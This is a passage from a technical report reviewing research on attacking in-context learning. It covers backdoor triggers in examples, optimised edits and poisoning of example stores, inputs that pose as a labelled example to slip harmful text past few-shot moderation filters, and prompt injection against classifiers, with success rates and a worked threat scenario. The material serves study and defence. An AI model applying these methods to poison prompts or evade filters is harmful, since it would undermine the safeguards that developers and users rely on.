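Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's higher success rates to its greater ability to follow patterns and instructions. There is good evidence for this in these two models. GPT-4's rate was higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of trigger and mixture, and clean accuracy suggests that GPT-3.5 barely learned the word trigger. Naming the trigger in the instruction widened the gap between the models.

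Xiang and colleagues claim more broadly that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. Their averages over the six tasks only partly support this. The accuracy figures below are means of their published results without an attack.

| Model | Accuracy without an attack | BadChain success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 66.4% | 87.1% |
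| Llama 2 | 57.9% | 76.6% |

The most accurate model was the most vulnerable to the attack and the least accurate was the least vulnerable, but PaLM 2 was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 despite being ten points less accurate. Four models are too few to establish a trend. Taking a majority vote over ten answers from the same model usually improves accuracy, and the attack was at least as successful with voting as without it in 41 of 48 comparisons.

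ICLAttack gives the clearest evidence against a general rule, because it compares models of different sizes from the same family. These are its success rates on SST-2 with a trigger sentence:

| Family | Billions of weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 1.3, 6.7, 30, 66 | 98.68%, 99.78%, 85.15%, 98.24% |
| MPT | 7, 30 | 99.67%, 96.81% |
| Falcon | 7, 40, 180 | 96.15%, 93.51%, 86.58% |

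Larger Falcon models were less vulnerable, while OPT showed no consistent trend with size. Zhao and colleagues also tried an attack modelled on *DecodingTrust*, with altered examples and a malicious instruction, on GPT-Neo, an open model with only 1.3 billion weights. It succeeded 89.11% of the time, far more often than the 35% that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 when the instruction named the trigger. The prompts differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a weak model can clearly still be vulnerable.

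The kind of link the model has to learn probably matters more than its general ability. Small models can easily copy the label that followed an identical sentence, and a larger model may be better at noticing that a review contradicts its label. A model needs more skill to carry out an extra step in a calculation, or to work out from a few examples that a stray token reverses the answer.

All the language models in these trigger experiments date from 2023 or earlier. The memory attack by Dong and colleagues, in which the victim's name or product acts much like a trigger, was also tested on a slightly newer model, GPT-4o. In web shopping, GPT-4o followed the planted records more often than GPT-4 did, but on multiple-choice questions the two followed them equally often.

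## Can small edits to correctly labelled examples change the answers?

ICLAttack used correct labels, but the attacker also had to put a trigger in the test input. Other attacks alter only a few letters or words in the examples' text and leave the labels and the test input unchanged. These attacks suit an attacker who can write an example's text but can't choose its label, such as the stranger who reports a bug to a project that uses Dosu.

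Small edits can change the answers, but the size of the effect varies widely by model and study. In the one study with detailed results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both models lost about ten points of accuracy. The largest effects were in small open models, and one of the attacks did much worse when other researchers reran it.

### The attack as a search problem

The attacker wants edits that make the correct label as unlikely as possible:

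minimise M(y | [t; D_δ; x]) over δ₁, …, δ_N, subject to sim(xᵢ, xᵢ + δᵢ) ≥ ε for every i

D_δ = (x₁ + δ₁, y₁), …, (x_N + δ_N, y_N)

As before, t is the instruction, x is the test input and M gives the model's probabilities. The true label of x is y. The i-th of the N examples has text xᵢ and label yᵢ. The edit to that text is δᵢ, and the plus sign means applying it. The function sim measures how similar the edited text is to the original, and ε is the lowest similarity allowed. Minimising the probability of the true label is one way to maximise the model's error.

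The attacker doesn't need to push that probability to zero, only below that of another label.

Trying every combination of edits is impossible. If a prompt has 160 words and each can stay as it is or change in one of four ways, there are 5¹⁶⁰ versions. The attacks differ mainly in how they search this space and what information about the model they require.

### Searching with the model's scores

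Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, introduced an attack called advICL. (They are a different group from the one behind *DecodingTrust*.) It works through the examples one word at a time:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct label falls.
2. Start with the word whose deletion caused the largest fall, and try four changes: inserting a character, deleting one, swapping two, or replacing the whole word.
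3. Keep the change that lowers the score most, provided that the example's embedding still has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original.
4. Move to the next word, and stop when the model's answer changes or the words run out.

The search doesn't require the model's weights, but it does require the score of the correct label after every trial. The paper doesn't report a query count, but its procedure implies one query per word to rank the words and four per word to try changes. Attacking a single test input through eight reviews with 20 different words each would therefore take up to about 800 queries.

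Wang, Liu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B on four tasks. Besides SST-2 and DBpedia, they used TREC, which asks what type of answer a question calls for, and RTE, which asks whether one text implies another. Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified test inputs that the model gets wrong after the edits. These are the results for LLaMA-7B:

| Task | Clean accuracy, 8 examples | Success, 1 example | Success, 4 examples | Success, 8 examples |
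|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 77.8% | 59.39% | 91.33% | 97.72% |
| SST-2 | 92.2% | 41.90% | 44.01% | 56.42% |
| TREC | 58.4% | 41.95% | 78.43% | 90.75% |
| RTE | 61.8% | 77.63% | 99.66% | 100% |

In one DBpedia case, LLaMA-7B classified an article about a footballer as "Athlete", with a probability of 89%. The four examples in the prompt were about a river, a plant, a frog and a record. After small edits to these examples, the model answered "Artist", with a probability of 48%.

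The 100% on RTE is less impressive because the model was right only 61.8% of the time on a task with two possible answers. It may have barely preferred many of its correct answers, which would make them easier to change. With both LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, the attack did worst on SST-2, where their clean accuracy was highest.

The prompt's layout also affected how often the attack succeeded. With eight examples, the success rate against LLaMA-7B rose from 56.42% to 87.05% when the researchers used a simpler SST-2 prompt without cues such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:".

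Whether people would notice the edits depends on what they are looking for. Annotators read 100 successful attacks for each task and number of examples, and judged 88% to 96% of them acceptable in meaning, grammar and fluency, but they weren't asked to look for tampering. In the footballer case, one edit swaps two letters in "River", which a proofreader would catch but might take for a typo.

### Do more examples make a prompt more vulnerable?

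Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning becomes less robust as the number of examples grows. Robustness did fall in their experiment as examples were added, but the attacker could also edit more text. The similarity limit applies to each example separately, so an attacker with eight examples has about eight times as many words to edit as an attacker with one. The experiment therefore shows that controlling more examples helps the attacker, but not that a prompt with one edited example becomes less robust when the developer adds seven unedited ones.

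Adding examples can lower accuracy even without an attacker. *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* found that accuracy fell as the number of examples grew when the examples differed from the test inputs, for instance in subject or dialect.

### Edits that work on unseen inputs

Someone who plants an edited review in the shop's example store doesn't know which review will arrive next, and edits made for one test input often have little effect on others. When advICL's edits were tested on other RTE questions, using LLaMA-7B with eight examples, accuracy rose slightly.

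Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a second version, Transferable-advICL. It picks 15 inputs that the model classifies correctly and runs the search on each in random order. It keeps a new set of edits only if they do at least as much damage across all 15 inputs as the best set so far. It goes through the inputs three times, which could take 36,000 queries or more by the estimate above.

The table shows the relative fall in LLaMA-7B's accuracy on unseen inputs, with eight examples in the prompt:

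| Task | Edits made for one input | Edits made for 15 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 32.96% | 72.32% |
| SST-2 | 23.80% | 40.95% |
| TREC | 8.57% | 50.08% |
| RTE | −2.22% | 9.66% |

Accuracy on SST-2 fell from 93.65% to 55.30%, close to guessing, which would make the shop's classifier nearly useless. RTE went from the easiest target to the hardest, which fits the idea that the edits for single inputs mostly changed answers the model was unsure of.

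The link between the number of examples and vulnerability is also weaker here. Going from one example to eight strengthened the transferable attack on SST-2 and TREC, barely changed it on DBpedia, and halved its effect on RTE.

In *Fooling GPT with Adversarial In-Context Examples for Text Classification*, Ranjan, Sun and colleagues (2023) also optimised slight edits to examples, and report that performance fell by up to 50% without a change in meaning. This maximum doesn't indicate the typical loss. They don't state in the abstract which models they attacked, what access the search needed or how many queries it made, so the figure is hard to compare with advICL's.

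### What happened when others reran advICL

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, ran advICL on LLaMA-2-7B, the successor to LLaMA-7B, with eight examples. They computed the success rate in an equivalent way, but their results were far lower:

| Task | Original, LLaMA-7B | Rerun, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
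| SST-2 | 56.42% | 33.64% |
| TREC | 90.75% | 18.69% |
| RTE | 100% | 14.32% |

The average over their six datasets was 24.13%. The newer model probably explains some of the gap, since its clean accuracy on RTE and TREC was higher. But a fall from 100% to 14% is so large that differences in the set-up may matter too.

Choosing examples by similarity to the test input made the attack somewhat stronger, with average success rates between 27.68% and 31.49% depending on the search method. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on examples that resemble the input. The attack succeeded much more often, at 77.20%, against a classifier that compared the model's output with stored outputs for labelled examples.

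In the same study, an attack that swapped the examples' labels succeeded 88.78% of the time. An attacker who can choose the labels therefore has little reason to use typos, unless someone checks the labels.

### Searching with gradients

An attacker with the model's weights can search more efficiently. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, add a few learned tokens to the end of each example. They want the model to give one target label whatever the test input is, so they minimise

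L = −log M(y_T | [t; D_δ; x])

where y_T is the target label, such as Positive. L falls as the model becomes more confident in that label.

The search starts with arbitrary tokens and repeats three steps in each round. First, it computes the gradient of L, which estimates how L would change if the numbers representing each added token changed slightly. Second, it uses the gradient to shortlist the vocabulary tokens most likely to lower L. Third, it runs the model on a random selection from the shortlist and keeps the tokens that lower L most. This third step is needed because the estimate is only reliable for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The number of model runs is roughly the number of rounds times the size of the random selection, both of which the attacker chooses.

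Zhou and colleagues learned the tokens from two reviews and tested them on 1,000 others. The table shows accuracy on SST-2's negative reviews before and after an attack meant to make the model label them Positive. A 2025 revision of the paper includes Llama 3.1.

| Model | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 87.8% → 0.0% | 93.8% → 2.0% | 93.0% → 0.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.2% → 42.2% | 81.4% → 19.0% | 82.6% → 0.8% |
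| LLaMA-13B | 76.4% → 37.8% | 88.0% → 13.4% | 90.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% → 73.4% | 91.6% → 8.2% | 81.0% → 0.0% |

With eight examples, all four models called nearly every review Positive. As with advICL, the attacker edited every example, so the trend across the columns doesn't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more edits. The trend also reversed in one test on news topics. After the attack, LLaMA-7B recognised none of the world news and 20% of the sports articles with four examples, but 29.6% and 56% with eight.

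Gradients mattered more for the newer model. A search that tried tokens and used only the resulting value of L worked as well as the gradient search against LLaMA-13B with eight examples. It failed against Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy on negative reviews rose from 81.0% to 84.8%.

Zhou and colleagues also tried an attack modelled on advICL that only introduced typos from neighbouring keys. With eight examples, average accuracy over positive and negative reviews fell from 87.6% to 54.3% with LLaMA-7B, but only from 89.2% to 84.7% with Llama 3.1 8B. Together with Yu and colleagues' results, this suggests that advICL's original success rates don't apply to newer models.

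The learned tokens still worked when the researchers attached them to different examples, and tokens learned on one set of film reviews worked on another. Each test used the same model the tokens were learned on, so the results don't show that the tokens would work on a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

A person reading the examples would probably notice the added tokens, which are whole words unrelated to the review. Zhou and colleagues call the attack "imperceptible" because it adds only a few tokens to the examples, though they describe those tokens as semantically incongruous. They found that the tokens only slightly raised the prompt's perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model), so a filter based on perplexity would have trouble catching them.

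### Distorting the model's internal representations

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called ICLPoison. It looks for edits that change what an open model computes internally, and relies on those edits affecting other models in a similar way. The attack doesn't need the test input, its label or any access to the target model.

The attack uses the list of numbers that the model holds for the prompt's last token after each layer, called the hidden state. Earlier research had linked these lists to the model's grasp of the task. For each example, the attacker builds a short prompt from that example and a stand-in query, and solves

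maximise over δ: min over ℓ of ‖ h_ℓ(x) ÷ ‖h_ℓ(x)‖ − h_ℓ(δ(x)) ÷ ‖h_ℓ(δ(x))‖ ‖

Here x is the example's text (not the test input), δ(x) is the edited text, and h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ. Dividing by the length makes layers with large and small values comparable. An edit that moved three layers by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 would score 0.1, so the attacker has to disturb every layer to get a high score. The researchers chose this rule because adding random noise to all of LLaMA-2-7B's layers had hurt accuracy more than adding it to one.

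Three kinds of edit were tested: replacing words with near-synonyms, replacing single characters, and adding tokens at the end. Each example could have at most five edits. For the GPT models, the edits were made on LLaMA-2-7B, and each prompt contained five edited examples. The last three columns give accuracy after each kind of edit.

| Model | Task | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
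|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 74.2% |
| | Grammar (CoLA) | 75.6% | 76.3% | 58.1% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| | News topics (AG) | 85.6% | 80.7% | 76.2% | 73.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4 | Film reviews (SST-2) | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 82.3% |
| | Grammar (CoLA) | 85.8% | 82.1% | 73.1% | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| | News topics (AG) | 90.4% | 87.3% | 83.2% | 83.1% | 84.7% |

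Across the study's five tasks, GPT-4 lost an average of 10.6 points when the examples were edited with synonyms, 8.9 with changed characters and 11.3 with added tokens. GPT-3.5 lost 12.8, 11.4 and 14.3 points. Random labels lowered their scores by only 4.2 and 1.6 points. The study didn't compare these edits with random synonyms or typos, so some of the loss may come from the examples being clumsy rather than from the search for damaging edits.

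The same edits did far more damage to open models. These are the SST-2 results with synonyms:

| Model | Clean | Edits made on the same model | Edits made on LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 88.6% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 83.8% | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-J-6B | 85.4% | 14.8% | 31.7% |
| MPT-7B | 89.0% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

These figures are hard to explain. SST-2 has two labels, so a model guessing at random should score about 50%. To score 18.5% using only valid labels, a model would have to choose the wrong one most of the time, and nothing in the objective favours a wrong label over the right one. The models may have written something other than a valid label, which would count as an error, but the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

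Replacing five words per example with synonyms cut LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy by 70 points. Models usually lost only 3 to 16 points when Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences. Optimised edits could do more harm than random sentences, but a gap this wide needs an independent check.

A real attacker would rarely control every example. When the researchers edited 10% of the SST-2 examples available to LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy fell by more than 7 points, and when they edited 20%, it fell by 15. If each prompt uses five examples drawn at random, about 41% of prompts would contain at least one edited example when 10% of the available examples are edited (1 − 0.9⁵).

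Replacing words with synonyms is the hardest of the three edits to spot because the result still reads as a sentence. He, Xu and colleagues concede that people can easily detect the added tokens.

### Which attacks would work on a hosted GPT model?

A hosted model is one that customers can only reach through the provider's interface, without access to its weights.

| Attack | Access needed | Queries to the target model | Visibility of the edits |
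|---|---|---|---|
| advICL | Label probabilities | Up to about 5 per word, for each test input | Misspellings and odd words |
| Transferable-advICL | Label probabilities | Up to about 45 times as many | Misspellings and odd words |
| Gradient-guided search | Weights | Not possible through a hosted interface | Unrelated words |
| ICLPoison | Weights of any similar open model | None | Low for synonyms, high for added tokens |

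ICLPoison is the most practical of the four. The attacker can prepare the edits on their own computer and only has to get them into the example store. It is also the only one with published results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, the attacker can't choose which reviews the classifier gets wrong, so the likely result is more mistakes overall.

Both versions of advICL are possible if the interface returns label probabilities. If it returns only the written label, the attacker can't tell which edits are helping until the answer changes. The attacker could buy access to the same model and rebuild the prompt instead of sending queries through the shop's product. The shop wouldn't see those queries, but the attacker would need to know or guess the instruction, the layout and the other examples.

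The gradient-guided search can't run on a hosted model, but an attacker could learn the tokens on an open model and hope they transfer. Yu and colleagues report that many of the attacks they tested carried over from LLaMA-2-7B to larger LLaMA-2 models and to Mistral-7B, but these are all open models, and the tests didn't include the gradient-guided search.

None of these results covers a GPT model newer than GPT-4. He, Xu and colleagues' (2025) ICLPoison paper was peer-reviewed, but peer review is not independent replication, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on a GPT model from 2025 or 2026. The ten-point loss is therefore the best available estimate for GPT-4, but only weak evidence of how later models would perform.

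## Can the text being classified pass itself off as an example?

Changing the examples in a prompt requires access to the prompt, the example store or something that feeds them, but whoever writes the text being classified can imitate an example without that access. They can write an input that looks like one more finished example followed by a new, harmless item, and the model may label the harmless item instead of the text it was supposed to judge. In the one study here that measured this directly, a small open model missed every harmful text it would otherwise have caught, and a much larger model missed about 90% or more.

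### One string with no fixed boundaries

Suppose the shop also uses a few-shot classifier to keep abusive reviews off its website. An abusive customer could submit a single text in two parts:

| Part of the prompt | What the developer intended | How the model may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | Instruction |
| Three labelled reviews | Examples | Examples |
| Start of the customer's text: an abusive review with a label | Test input | A fourth example |
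| Rest of the customer's text: a harmless review | Test input | Test input |

In the notation used earlier, t is the instruction and D is the set of examples. The customer's text x′ consists of the abusive review x, its label y and the harmless review b, so

[t; D; x′] = [t; D, (x, y); b]

The left side shows how the developer's software assembled the prompt. The right side is an ordinary prompt with one more example and b as the test input. If the customer copies the developer's layout exactly, both sides are the same string, and no model could tell from the text alone which one the developer meant. If the layout differs, the model could use the difference to tell them apart, but it may give that difference too little weight.

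In the fake example, the customer can give the abusive review its correct label, because the aim is only to move that review out of the position that the model labels. The filter lets the abusive review through even if the model can classify both reviews correctly. False labels and typos instead make the model worse at the task.

Chat interfaces make the examples and the customer's text less alike. If the developer writes the examples as simulated turns, real role markers separate them from the customer's text. A customer who controls only the wording of one message normally can't add such markers. Forging a whole turn requires control of the conversation history. But the markers may not be enough, because Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that a passage's style can outweigh them.

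### Prompt injection against classifiers

Posing as an example is closely related to other prompt injection attacks, in which a model treats data as part of its instructions or prompt structure. In *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, an early report on attacks against classifiers, Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2022) described a major security vulnerability in the public version of GPT-3 and found that handcrafted inputs significantly lowered the quality of text classification. They studied only models without fine-tuning, so their results don't carry over directly to models trained to follow instructions.

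Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the attack a formal definition. An application has a target task, made up of the developer's instruction t and the data x. The attacker has an injected task, made up of an instruction t_e and data x_e, and combines everything into one compromised text:

x̃ = A(x, t_e, x_e)

The model then receives [t; x̃] instead of [t; x]. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the injected task instead of the target task. A is the method of combining the parts, and the simplest method puts the injected task after the original data.

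Posing as an example only partly fits this definition. The attacker swaps in a new item, b, which plays the role of x_e, but relies on the developer's own instruction instead of injecting one. Liu and colleagues specify that prompt injection adds an instruction, with or without data, and not data alone. The closest attack in their benchmark is "fake completion", which adds a made-up answer to the target task so that the task appears finished, and then gives the model the injected task.

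They tested five attacks on GPT-4, using seven tasks that each served as both target and injected task, and measured GPT-4's score on the injected task during the attack. The average score was 0.62 when the attack simply added the injected task and 0.70 with fake completion. Combining several methods raised it to about 0.75, almost as high as GPT-4's average of 0.76 when it received the injected tasks directly.

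In the cases most relevant to a filter, the target and injected tasks were the same kind of classification. The real text and the attacker's item always had different labels, and for spam and hate speech the real text was always the harmful one. The table gives the results of the combined attack:

| Classifier | GPT-4's accuracy without an attack | Share of attacks in which GPT-4 gave the label of the attacker's item |
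|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Hate speech | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Sentiment | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Each attack figure comes from 100 pairs of texts, so differences of a few points mean little. Some of the successes against the hate-speech classifier may be ordinary mistakes, because it was often wrong even without an attack.

GPT-4 followed the injected task even though the interface separated the developer's instruction, in a system message, from the data, in a user message. However, the combined attack included an explicit new instruction, so the result doesn't show that a fake example alone would have worked.

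Across ten models, the attack tended to work better on larger ones, with a correlation of 0.63 between model size and the attack's average score. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Ten models from different companies are weak evidence for that, and some of the sizes, including GPT-4's, are unofficial.

### Three attacks without queries

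*ICL-Evader*, the source of the classifier formula used throughout this report, directly tests whether the text being classified can pass itself off as an example. It assumes an attacker who can't see the model's weights or query the model while preparing the text. Most people who post comments or reviews are in this position, since sending a spam filter many trial messages could get them blocked.

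They attacked classifiers for three tasks: sorting film reviews by sentiment, detecting toxic comments, and detecting the promotion of illicit goods or services. Their main classifier was Llama 3.1 8B with 32 randomly chosen examples. They tried three attacks:

- Asserting a label: the text includes one or more statements that it belongs to the harmless class.
- Posing as an example: the text appears as a finished example with a label, followed by a harmless item without one.
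- Burying the text: the attacker surrounds it with many harmless texts.

They then tried the best settings on DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model released in August 2025. The table shows each classifier's recall on the harmful class (negative reviews in the sentiment task) and how far each attack lowered it.

| Task | Model | Recall without an attack | Fall: asserting a label | Fall: posing as an example | Fall: burying the text |
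|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.979 | 0.196 | 0.879 | 0.979 |
| Toxic comments | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.884 | 0.692 | 0.884 | 0.832 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.840 | 0.080 | 0.822 | 0.408 |
| Illicit promotion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | 0.789 | 0.957 | 0.479 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.748 | 0.602 | 0.748 | 0.145 |

Disguising the text as an example was the only attack that worked well on both models in all three tasks. Llama's recall fell to zero in every task. DeepSeek still detected 10% of the negative reviews and about 2% of the toxic comments, but none of the illicit promotions.

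One reason may be the wording of the classifier's instruction. The prompts He and colleagues print tell the model that it will see a set of labelled messages and should then give the category of the last one. In an attacked prompt, the last message is the harmless one, so a model that labels it has followed the instruction. A clearer instruction may not be enough, though, since Llama did no better when He and colleagues enclosed the test input in random tags as a defence.

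### How much did the attacker need to know?

The success of posing as an example can depend on the label names and the cues, the words that introduce each text and its label. He et al. tested the attack on Llama with four pairs of cues and two sets of label names, for eight combinations per task. With all eight, the attack removed the classifier's entire recall for toxic comments, but for illicit promotion the share removed ranged from 18% to 100%. He et al. describe the attack as remarkably insensitive to the choice of cues, but an attacker who can't send queries wouldn't know which combination works best and could choose a poor one.

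The tests also gave the attacker some help. When He and colleagues chose the harmless items, they left out any that the target classifier had wrongly flagged as harmful. A real outsider would need to query the classifier to do the same. Without this selection, the attack should fail whenever the classifier mislabels the harmless item. Llama wrongly flagged 13.4% of harmless texts in the illicit-promotion task, so its recall might have fallen to about 0.13 instead of zero, which would still make it almost useless as a classifier.

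The settings raise a similar problem, because the researchers chose them by trying many combinations on the Llama classifier itself, which the attacker in their scenario couldn't do. Llama's figures are the best results from that search. DeepSeek's figures are a fairer measure of an attack without queries, because the settings came from Llama, but they may underestimate an attack tuned for DeepSeek.

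A single fake example was usually enough, and adding more helped little. Moving the harmful text to the middle of several fake examples also made little difference in most cases.

### Asserting a label

Asserting a label lowered recall on toxic comments by 0.692 for Llama but only 0.080 for DeepSeek. On sentiment, recall fell by 0.953 for Llama and 0.196 for DeepSeek. Yet He and colleagues describe the results on the two models as generally consistent. That is true only for illicit promotion, where the attack removed about 80% of each model's recall. In the other two tasks, the attack worked very well on Llama, the small model, but mostly failed on DeepSeek.

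The Llama figures are uncertain. He and colleagues give a fall of 0.789 for illicit promotion in their table of the best settings, but later list 95.5% as the undefended success rate of the same attack in the same task. For toxic comments, the first figure is 69.2% and the later one is 62.2%. They write that the later tests used the strongest version of each attack, but that can't explain why the figure rose for illicit promotion and fell for toxic comments.

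The claim's position had a more consistent effect: claims at the end of the text worked better than claims at the start in all three tasks, which fits the recency bias that Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found in GPT-3. Repeating the claim usually made the attack more effective, up to a point. With illicit promotion, one claim at the end lowered recall by 0.611, and using more than eight added little.

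DeepSeek's resistance in two tasks contrasts with Liu and colleagues' finding that larger models tend to be more vulnerable. A difference between the attacks could explain this. Liu and colleagues' combined attack gives the model a new task, which a more capable model is better able to carry out. The attack here only makes a claim about the text, and a more capable model may be better at detecting that the claim contradicts the rest of the text.

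### When the harmful text is one of many

Burying a harmful text among harmless ones can get the model to give the attacker's label even if it treats all the material as one test input, because most of that input is harmless. The attack worked best with sixteen harmless texts, and its success rate levelled off or fell with more. Formatting that would hide the added texts from human readers didn't weaken the attack, so visitors to a website might see only the harmful text.

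The model may not be wrong in every case. The sentiment prompt asks for the sentiment of the whole text, so Positive is a reasonable answer when 16 positive reviews surround a negative one. But the toxicity prompt asks whether the text contains toxic language, and adding harmless text doesn't change the correct answer.

DeepSeek's results fit this distinction. Under the attack, it lost all of its recall on negative reviews, 49% on toxic comments, and 19% on illicit promotion, where the prompt asks whether the text involves promoting illicit goods or services. Llama lost 94% of its recall on toxic comments, so the amount of harmless text seems to have influenced it even though the question made that amount irrelevant.

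### Would removing the examples help?

If the fake example works by imitating the real ones, a developer might expect a zero-shot prompt to be safer. The DeepSeek results could test this, but He and colleagues are unclear about how many examples its prompt contained. They write that DeepSeek performed best with no examples, but they refer to a results table whose caption gives 32 examples for every classifier. The recall figures in that table match those implied by all three attacks on DeepSeek, so the researchers probably used the same set-up throughout, but the figures don't show whether it included no examples or 32.

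Text posing as an example cut DeepSeek's recall by about 90% or more in every task. This shows that removing the examples from a prompt offers little protection, provided DeepSeek's prompt had none. If it had 32, the results aren't evidence about whether removing them helps.

The formula suggests that removing the examples wouldn't remove the ambiguity. With D empty, the attacked prompt becomes

[t; x′] = [t; (x, y); b]

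which is an ordinary prompt with one example. The attacker has supplied the only example, and the model has no others to compare it with. On the other hand, a zero-shot prompt doesn't repeat the pattern of text and label many times, and its instruction needn't mention examples at all. The model would then have less reason to expect one. Only a test that changes the number of examples and nothing else could show which effect is stronger.

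Liu and colleagues tested their combined attack on GPT-4 with and without examples of the target task in the prompt, and the examples barely changed the attack's success. This suggests that removing the examples is unlikely to stop injected instructions, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for an attack that imitates the examples.

### Changing only words and letters

Older attacks on text classifiers replace words with synonyms, introduce typos, or insert invisible characters. They normally query the classifier many times to find out which changes work. To test these attacks without queries to the Llama classifier, He and colleagues let the attacker query a substitute model as often as they liked, then use the finished text on the Llama classifier. The substitute was a version of multilingual BERT (an older and much smaller language model) trained for the same task.

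The substitutes were 91% to 95% accurate, but the attacks hardly transferred to Llama. The best word-level attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. With up to 16 changes per text, it lowered Llama's recall by 0.08 on toxic comments, 0.10 on illicit promotion and 0.12 on sentiment. The other word-level attacks had a negligible effect.

He and colleagues take this as evidence that few-shot classifiers have different weaknesses from conventional ones. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that edits designed for BERT don't transfer well to Llama. Edits designed for a model more like Llama, or edits that use Llama's own answers, might do better. The word-level attacks also had to keep the text nearly as it was, while the other three could add whole sentences or many extra texts.

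For an outsider without queries, though, adding text was clearly more effective. It is also easier to spot. A moderator may still be able to read the harmful text at the start of the message, but would also see an unrelated comment after it. Software could flag messages that are unusually long or contain hidden formatting.

### Tests on a current GPT model

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, tested gpt-6-luna, a current GPT model that returns a probability for each permitted label, and two other recent models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The models sorted texts into four categories, and the researchers added text meant to move the answer to a wrong category they had chosen. They describe prompts made up of a text and a question about it, and do not mention labelled examples.

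They call an answer a hijack if the model gives the attacker's category and had not chosen it for the clean text. The table shows hijacks as a share of all attacked texts, calculated from their published counts. These shares are slightly too low because the total includes texts that the model had already put in the attacker's category, which can't count as hijacks.

| Task | gpt-6-luna | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
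|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 22.8% | 14.2% | 18.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 41.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Questions to a public forum (Yahoo Answers) | 44.5% | 18.7% | 28.9% |

gpt-6-luna classified 99.5% of the unaltered encyclopedia entries correctly, yet two-fifths of the attacks on them succeeded. Kimi-K3 was equally accurate on the unaltered entries, but attacks on it almost always failed. On the forum questions, where accuracy on unaltered text was only 73.5% to 77.5%, attacks succeeded more often against all three models than they did on the encyclopedia entries. The added texts differed between tasks, so only models within the same row can be compared directly.

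The averages also hide large differences between attacks. In a separate test on news articles, one short note hijacked 60% of gpt-6-luna's answers, 27% of Kimi-K3's and 21% of Qwen3.8-Flash's. A slightly longer note raised these rates to 99%, 100% and 100%. Yao and colleagues wrote the longer note without querying any of the models, the same condition that the attacks in *ICL-Evader* met. DeepSeek's resistance to claims about toxic comments is therefore a poor predictor of how a newer model would respond to different wording.

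The prompts didn't tell the models to ignore instructions in the text, so a developer who included that instruction might get lower rates. Each added text stated a category or gave an instruction, and none was written to look like a finished example. Nobody appears to have published a test of that attack on a GPT model from 2025 or 2026.

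## What do manipulated examples do to generated text?

Besides causing wrong labels in classification, manipulated examples can make a model that writes free text give false statements, change its attitude or disclose personal data. In one test, GPT-4 disclosed none of 18 kinds of personal data when the prompt had no examples, some after one example of disclosure and all after three. In another test, eight examples of bad advice led a 2026 Gemini model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, but they did not have this effect on several other recent models.

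### No fixed list of answers

The shop might also use a model to draft public replies to its reviews. The prompt contains three reviews, each with a reply that the shop liked. These replies show the model what tone to take, how long to write and what a reply may contain, such as the offer of a refund, and the developer can't convey one of these without the others. If someone adds an example in which a polite reply quotes the customer's phone number, the model may imitate the politeness, the use of a phone number or both. Software can't check the reply against a list of permitted outputs, as it can with a label.

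Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, write generation as

y ~ P(y | (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K), x)

The K examples pair inputs xᵢ with outputs yᵢ, x is the test input, and y is the text that the model writes. The sign ~ stands for the method by which the software picks the tokens. Unless that method always takes the likeliest token, the same prompt can give different texts, so a manipulated example changes how often a bad reply appears. If each reply has a probability p of being bad, independently of the others, the chance of at least one bad reply among n is

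1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reply has a 1% chance of showing a problem, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% over 100 replies but only about 10% over ten. A developer who reads ten drafts would probably miss the problem, while customers would see it within a week.

### Wrong answers in the examples

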